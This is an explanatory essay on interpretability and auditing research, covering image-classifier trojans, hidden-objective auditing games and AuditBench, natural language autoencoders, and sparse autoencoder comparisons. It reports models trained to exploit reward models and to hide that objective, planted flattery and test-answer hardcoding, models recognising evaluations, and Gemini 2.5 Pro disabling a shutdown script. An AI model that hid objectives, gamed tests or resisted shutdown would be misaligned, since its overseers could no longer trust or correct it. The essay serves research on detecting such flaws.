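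Most interpretability tools could not be used in this test because they explain how a network handles images that the user already has. A map of the pixels behind a decision can't reveal the smiley to someone who has no image containing it. Casper and colleagues gave 16 of these tools an easier task, which was to highlight the trigger in images that contained it. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

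That left feature synthesis, which generates new inputs that strongly activate a chosen part or output of a network. Casper knew of only nine suitable methods. Four were versions of feature visualization. TABOR came from research on detecting trojans, and another method optimized the pixels of a patch until it fooled the classifier. Two used an image generator to make patches that look like real objects. The ninth, SNAFUE, searched a set of natural images for ones that affect the network the same way a synthetic patch does.

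Each method received the wrong label and generated 100 images meant to reveal the trigger. The researchers showed the ten best to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw images from all nine methods together. They had the highest average success rate, 49%, though not by a statistically significant margin.

SNAFUE, the two generator methods and one version of feature visualization did best individually. TABOR and two other versions of feature visualization showed no convincing success, and no method helped people find the style trojans. Casper and colleagues recommended using several methods together rather than searching for one perfect method, because each makes different assumptions about what an image should look like and so fails on different trojans. They also found that visualizing ten internal neurons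 linked to the wrong label helped less than visualizing the output for that label. They thought groups of neurons probably recognise a trigger together. If so, studying a few neurons may not reveal what a whole model does.

Casper had helped invent the benchmark and three of the best methods, so the ranking needed a test by outsiders. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier, since someone who sees a blurry, pronged shape may well pick "fork" from a list without being able to name it unaided.

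### The competition

The competition, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024, dealt with both problems. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* offered $4,000 for the best new method that beat 49%. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of image network.) It also offered $1,000 for identifying the trigger of each of four additional natural-feature trojans in the same classifier. Entrants knew the wrong label for each trojan, but they had one guess at the trigger and no list to choose from.

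Yun and colleagues set a new record on the original 12 trojans with an improved version of one of the generator methods. MIT CSAIL, which hosted the contest, ranked Moore and colleagues second, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow fourth. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists every guess at the secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Nicolson identified all four, as did Yun and colleagues. Moore and colleagues missed the carrot, and Tagade and Rumbelow mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, found only the spoon. One person's four guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that a method can help people recognise a trigger on a list without helping them name it.

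Nicolson's method produces words instead of pictures. He trained a simple mapping from the text side of CLIP, a model that links images and text, into the classifier's activations. He then measured how sensitive a label such as "drum" was to different words, and kept the words with a much stronger effect in the classifier with trojans than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Yun and colleagues also compared the classifier with a clean one. An engineer looking for a flaw that arose in normal training might have no clean version for comparison.

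Across the benchmark and the competition, at least one method had now helped people find each patch and natural-feature trojan, but none had helped them find the style trojans. Casper and colleagues suggested applying the same design to language models.

### A chatbot with a hidden objective

Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in an auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the first team trained a version of the chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models. These are networks trained to imitate human judgement, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The team made up 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the chatbot on documents that described these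 mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

The chatbot went on to exploit mistakes that it had only read about. All the 52 behaviours have in common is that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the team concluded that the chatbot had learned a general objective of scoring well. They also trained it never to reveal that objective.

Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After an open-ended search, they were told about one of its odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that succeeded had all found the few training documents about reward models, so they could read the list of behaviours or ask the chatbot for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

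One researcher on the best team used an SAE to find the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model phrases such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features (items in the SAE's dictionary) that became active. One feature responded to training text about mistakes in reward models. Anthropic's researchers at first thought they had extracted something the chatbot knew but would not say. They then ran an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same phrase, and it found the documents equally well.

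The SAE did have an advantage when an auditor started from the behaviour. Searching the data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette turned up only more recipes, but the SAE features that were active while the chatbot wrote the recipe included some about reward models. Switching these features on and off, the sort of controlled edit Casper wanted, also showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. But Anthropic said the work did not establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

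### Fifty-six models

Human auditors are slow, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead, which made it possible to compare many tools. The agent audited versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B that had each been given one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into the code.

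They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three other techniques also need no access to the model's internals. The agent can write the opening words of the model's answer, make the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. These techniques made no difference when the agent operated them itself. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested what they call scaffolding, in which a second language model generates many varied prompts for each technique.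 With scaffolding, the success rates rose to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%, the best results of all 13.

Tools that use the model's internals did worse. SAEs gave little benefit overall, except on one model with a hidden bias against regulating AI. There they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but the scaffolded versions of plain text and answer openings reached 15. Adjusting models' activations to try to make them more honest reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the adjusted models reported faults they did not have.

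The agent often had the evidence but failed to use it. For the model that cheated on programming tasks, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent. Casper's image benchmark had also tested whether a tool leads its users to the right answer, but its users only had to pick from a list.

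### Auditing without the training data

In the 2025 game, auditors succeeded by finding the documents that had taught the chatbot its objective. A flaw that arises by accident may have no such documents, so in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that might work without them.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of activations into a few sentences, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from those sentences alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require the sentences to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another model. The sentences still often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in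 the input. The researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent was given the reward-pleasing chatbot from the 2025 game and an autoencoder trained only on general text. Without access to the training data, the agent identified the hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of runs with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on the same general text had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for mistakes by reward models in general. When the agent could search just the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it usually found them at once, and the autoencoder didn't help.

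This is an advance on the 2025 game, but the agent still failed more than five times in six. It also had some help, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a layer where earlier research had found a feature for mistakes by reward models. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer included mentions of particular quirks but never of reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

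### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than accidental ones. Casper and colleagues warned that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. Sheshadri and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own models, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that researchers can often interpret. Auditors in these tests also knew that there was a flaw to find, and an agent allowed ten guesses is not penalised for nine false alarms.

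AuditBench also gives direct evidence that results depend on how researchers plant a flaw. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had been trained more strictly not to confess. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a tool's advantage can disappear when researchers plant the same behaviour differently, its score is a poor guide to how it will do on a flaw that nobody planted. Planted flaws are more useful for comparing tools under known conditions and for finding where a promising one fails.

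Natural language autoencoders have already helped with some accidental flaws. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before the message gave any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples in the data. The tool led them to a cause they could check, but the flaw was already visible in the model's answers, whereas a trojan or a deceptive model would give no such sign until its trigger appeared.

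The researchers came closer to finding something hidden when they looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. According to Anthropic, the autoencoder's text showed such signs on 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, though Claude almost never voiced a suspicion. Nobody had planted the suspicion, so the researchers had no known answer to check the results against. Instead, they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and the signs became less common or stayed about the same. They concluded that the tool detects unspoken suspicion, but that its percentages are useful only for comparing one test with another.

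## Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods

Casper finished his twelve posts before SAEs became the most popular tool in mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 he added two more, in which he asked whether engineers could do anything better with SAEs than with the alternatives.

### Ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs. The company had already used an SAE to find recognisable concepts in a tiny transformer, and later that month it reported doing the same in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Casper was confident that the paper would include three kinds of demonstration found in earlier papers. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to show that SAEs could compete with other techniques.

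| What Anthropic would do | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that appears in the SAE's training data, competitively | 25% | No |
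| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| Show that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through an SAE | 20% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs because the SAE reconstructs them badly | 15% | No |
| Do latent adversarial training on SAE features | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a flaw that does not appear in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

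He then scored the paper by giving each result 1 − *p* if Anthropic achieved it and −*p* if not, where *p* was the probability he had assigned to that result. The total is the number of results achieved minus the sum of the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74, and Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations.

The result fell only slightly short of Casper's predictions. The probabilities he gave the seven failed tasks add up to 1, so he expected about one of them to succeed. If the seven are independent, his figures give roughly a one-in-three chance that all would fail. Which tasks failed is more informative than how many, because Anthropic did every task on the list except those that required comparing its method with another.

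A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, extended the test to the whole field and allowed another year. The resulting market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, resolved NO on 2 June 2025. Reaching eight required five of the seven accomplishments that Anthropic had missed, so the field could have made progress on several of them and still fallen short.

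### The charge of safety washing

Casper reviewed the paper in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day it came out. He called the experiments brilliant, but was starting to wonder whether practical safety work explained the team's agenda better than "safety washing", by which he meant scoring points about safety on social media, in the news and with governments. He thought the paper made sweeping claims and left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a neuron seems to mean one thing on one dataset and something else on another. He also linked Anthropic's publicity to a memo in which the venture capital firm a16z told policymakers that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem.

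Several commenters defended Anthropic. One pointed out that its researchers had said clearly that the problem was far from solved, and that Olah had just told the *New York Times* there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us". Another thought a16z was simply lying to governments. Casper found the first commenter's points basically fair but still asked where the misconception had come from. A third commenter argued that it was important to know whether SAEs work on large models. Independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but they could not test SAEs on large models. This seems a good enough reason for Anthropic to have started with that test, and a16z's exaggeration is poor evidence about Anthropic's motives.

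Casper had a stronger argument when a commenter asked whether steering counted as a practical task. Anthropic had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge so much that Claude kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. Casper replied that Anthropic should have chosen a list of edits in advance and compared SAEs with other ways of making them. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because training an SAE takes so much computing power up front.

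### Five tiers of rigour

In his fourteenth post, from October 2024, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers:

1. **Pontification.** A researcher looks at some results and asserts an interpretation, as when she announces a dog neuron after seeing one generated image.
2. **Basic science.** She makes a simple prediction from the interpretation and confirms it, for instance with photographs of dogs.
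3. **Toy or "streetlight" demonstrations.** She does a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or one that she picked because the method works there. Casper put the Golden Gate version of Claude here.
4. **Useful engineering.** She shows convincingly that her tool does a useful task better than other methods, or does one that they can't.
5. **Net safety benefit.** Her tool is competitive and also reduces risks more than it helps to build more powerful systems.

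Casper's favourite recent toy demonstration was a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues, who used SAEs to remove a known gender bias from a small model without data that separated gender from what the model was meant to predict. He liked it because people debugging a real model may not know in advance what they are looking for. A co-author later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which suggested that the task was easier than the researchers had thought.

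Casper's one example of useful engineering was a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues. They analysed the internals of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and found concepts that were new to skilled players. They then taught the players these concepts, which proved useful in chess. Casper thought this might still be the most impressive interpretability research to date, because improving experts' play is valuable in itself and may have been hard to do any other way. But he said the field had "barely" broken into useful engineering. He also cited no comparison with players who had only studied AlphaZero's games.

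Casper believed that nobody had shown a net safety benefit, and he had begun to wonder whether he should have worried less about interpretability failing and more about what would happen if it succeeded. He expected mechanistic tools to favour defenders, since removing an ability from a model is probably easier than adding one. But companies could also use the tools to make models more capable, and he doubted that outsiders could tell if they did. He had originally judged a tool only by whether it was useful to an engineer, who may have aims other than safety.

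In the post, Casper also made eight predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Each required SAEs to compete with other methods in a fair comparison, and his probabilities added up to 165%. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that if his colleagues got a good result on any one of the eight, they would probably publish it by itself, so the sum should be well under 100%. He advised Casper to predict what would happen by a certain date instead. Casper replied that he did expect about 1.65 of the results from the next paper, but he promised not to complain too much if it did one thing very well.

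Nanda had recently posted a forecasting question on whether anyone would, within a year, use SAEs or a similar technique to beat the baselines on a practical task. The forecast stood at 63%, which Casper thought surprisingly low. However, a single success would have been enough for a yes, and would not have shown whether SAEs were generally worth the effort for engineers.

### Detecting harmful requests

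Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked with Nanda at Google DeepMind, took up this broader question in a March 2025 report. Much like Casper, they reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

They chose the task of recognising harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

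A linear probe can draw on every activation at one point in the model, while the SAE classifiers used at most a few dozen features. The probe coped better with unfamiliar prompts, contrary to what Smith and colleagues expected. They had thought that a classifier built on a few clean concepts would have less room to learn accidental patterns. They measured the chance that a classifier would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

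Part of the trouble was that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

An SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One feature was very good at separating harmful from harmless prompts, but it was responding to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what the SAE had revealed. They suspected they could have found the problem without an SAE by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had done in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

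Kantamneni and colleagues had tested SAE probes on many datasets, including under conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. They found no consistent advantage over simpler classifiers, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two findings are not fully independent. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting requests to misuse biology.

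Smith and colleagues thought one failed task was weak evidence against SAEs, because "harmful intent" might be a fuzzy mixture of concepts that even a perfect SAE would not put into a few features. They were more worried that SAEs rarely beat baselines clearly, and that most of the clear wins came from niche or contrived settings. They made SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

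### Steering a model

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison that Casper had found missing from Anthropic's work on the Golden Gate Bridge. They ran two tests, each with 500 concepts taken from lists of SAE features. In the first, they tried to make two of Google's Gemma 2 models include each concept in their answers. Another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The second test measured how well each method detected a concept in a text, on the same scale as DeepMind's comparison.

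| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest such methods. It averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and adds the result to the activations to steer the model. It beat the SAE on both tests with only 144 example texts per concept, whereas Google DeepMind had used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute to produce its collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. But the methods that beat SAEs at detection work only if someone names the concept first, and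 the linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE at steering.

Using concepts from the SAEs' own lists should have favoured SAEs, but it also made the result depend on whether the lists described the features correctly. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatically written descriptions often named particular words and missed more abstract ideas, which at least partly explained the poor scores. When they used the example texts to choose a better feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

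Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that better labels could make steering work too. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere, discarded those that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features was about as good on several of the forums as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, though prompting was still better. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

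The paper fairly corrects the claim that SAEs steer badly, but it doesn't show that they match fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study and did not run LoRA on their own topics, which seem to have been easier, since prompting also did better on them. They also kept only the features that best matched a tag, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards whatever concept was on the list. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random features with the original labels, the results were about as poor as before. Their method also needs labelled data, so it gives up the main attraction of SAEs, their ability to find concepts nobody has labelled.

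### Starting with the simplest method

In December 2025, Nanda's team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It now thought it had learned little from this work, because nobody knew how accurate reconstructions had to be before they were useful.

The team now starts with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. Success on this task would convince them that they had moved towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more complicated only if those fail. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that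 was going to shut it down, they read its reasoning and found confusion in it about whether to finish the assigned problems first. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied.

Proxy tasks can also test understanding, so the approach allows basic science. A researcher may follow her curiosity for a couple of weeks if she then uses what she found to predict something outside interpretability. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, relies on tasks even less. He finds them useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The DeepMind team considers his group unusually successful at exploratory work.

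The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features that respond to whether a model knows facts about a person or place, but that once researchers know what they want to study, they do better to build a dataset and use a simpler method. The author who had acknowledged the success of deleting gendered words thought this left out an important case, in which nobody can build the dataset. For example, it might be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes. Another researcher doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into data as into interpretability. The practical case for SAEs depends a good deal on how often they do.

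The team's leading example of success comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The edit helped with a problem that mattered to people outside interpretability. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The 8% figure is hard to interpret, however, because several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it misbehave more, and it is hard to rule out side effects from an edit.

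This approach is close to what Casper had asked for in 2023, but he was one of many asking. Nanda's team credits "the thoughts of many others" in academia and AI safety. Casper's influence on the discussion is easier to trace. The forum LessWrong featured *EIS XIII* partly because a curator liked the idea of predicting research results.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, took the opposing view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He still wants to understand networks completely. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which can mislead, and complete understanding to using a proper debugger, which quickly reveals wrong assumptions. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future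 systems, which may be very different.

Gao thinks that ambitious work can be measured without practical tasks. He cites causal scrubbing and scores for how much of a model's performance an explanation preserves. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers have to make progress on weaker ones.

His evidence of progress is that circuits are getting smaller. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022, which predicts whether John gives the milk to Mary, contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models to be easier to interpret, and Gao can only guess that the method will extend to existing ones. The simpler explanations and somewhat stricter tests address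 one of Casper's old complaints, but the result still doesn't give engineers a tool for models already in use.

One commenter thought full understanding was unattainable because no person could hold all the detail a model absorbs from the world. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if Gao would settle for answers that were only more reliable. Another commenter defended the work because simpler methods may stop working. Using a signal from inside a model to correct it also makes that signal more likely to become hidden, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

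Christopher Potts, who worked on *AxBench*, also thinks the field needs deep theories. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he rejects the complaint that interpretability has never improved a model, because the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for some language models. He concedes much more about safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic analysis. If his livelihood depended on judging the risk of releasing a model, Potts would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term, but he would also invest seriously in interpretability because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.
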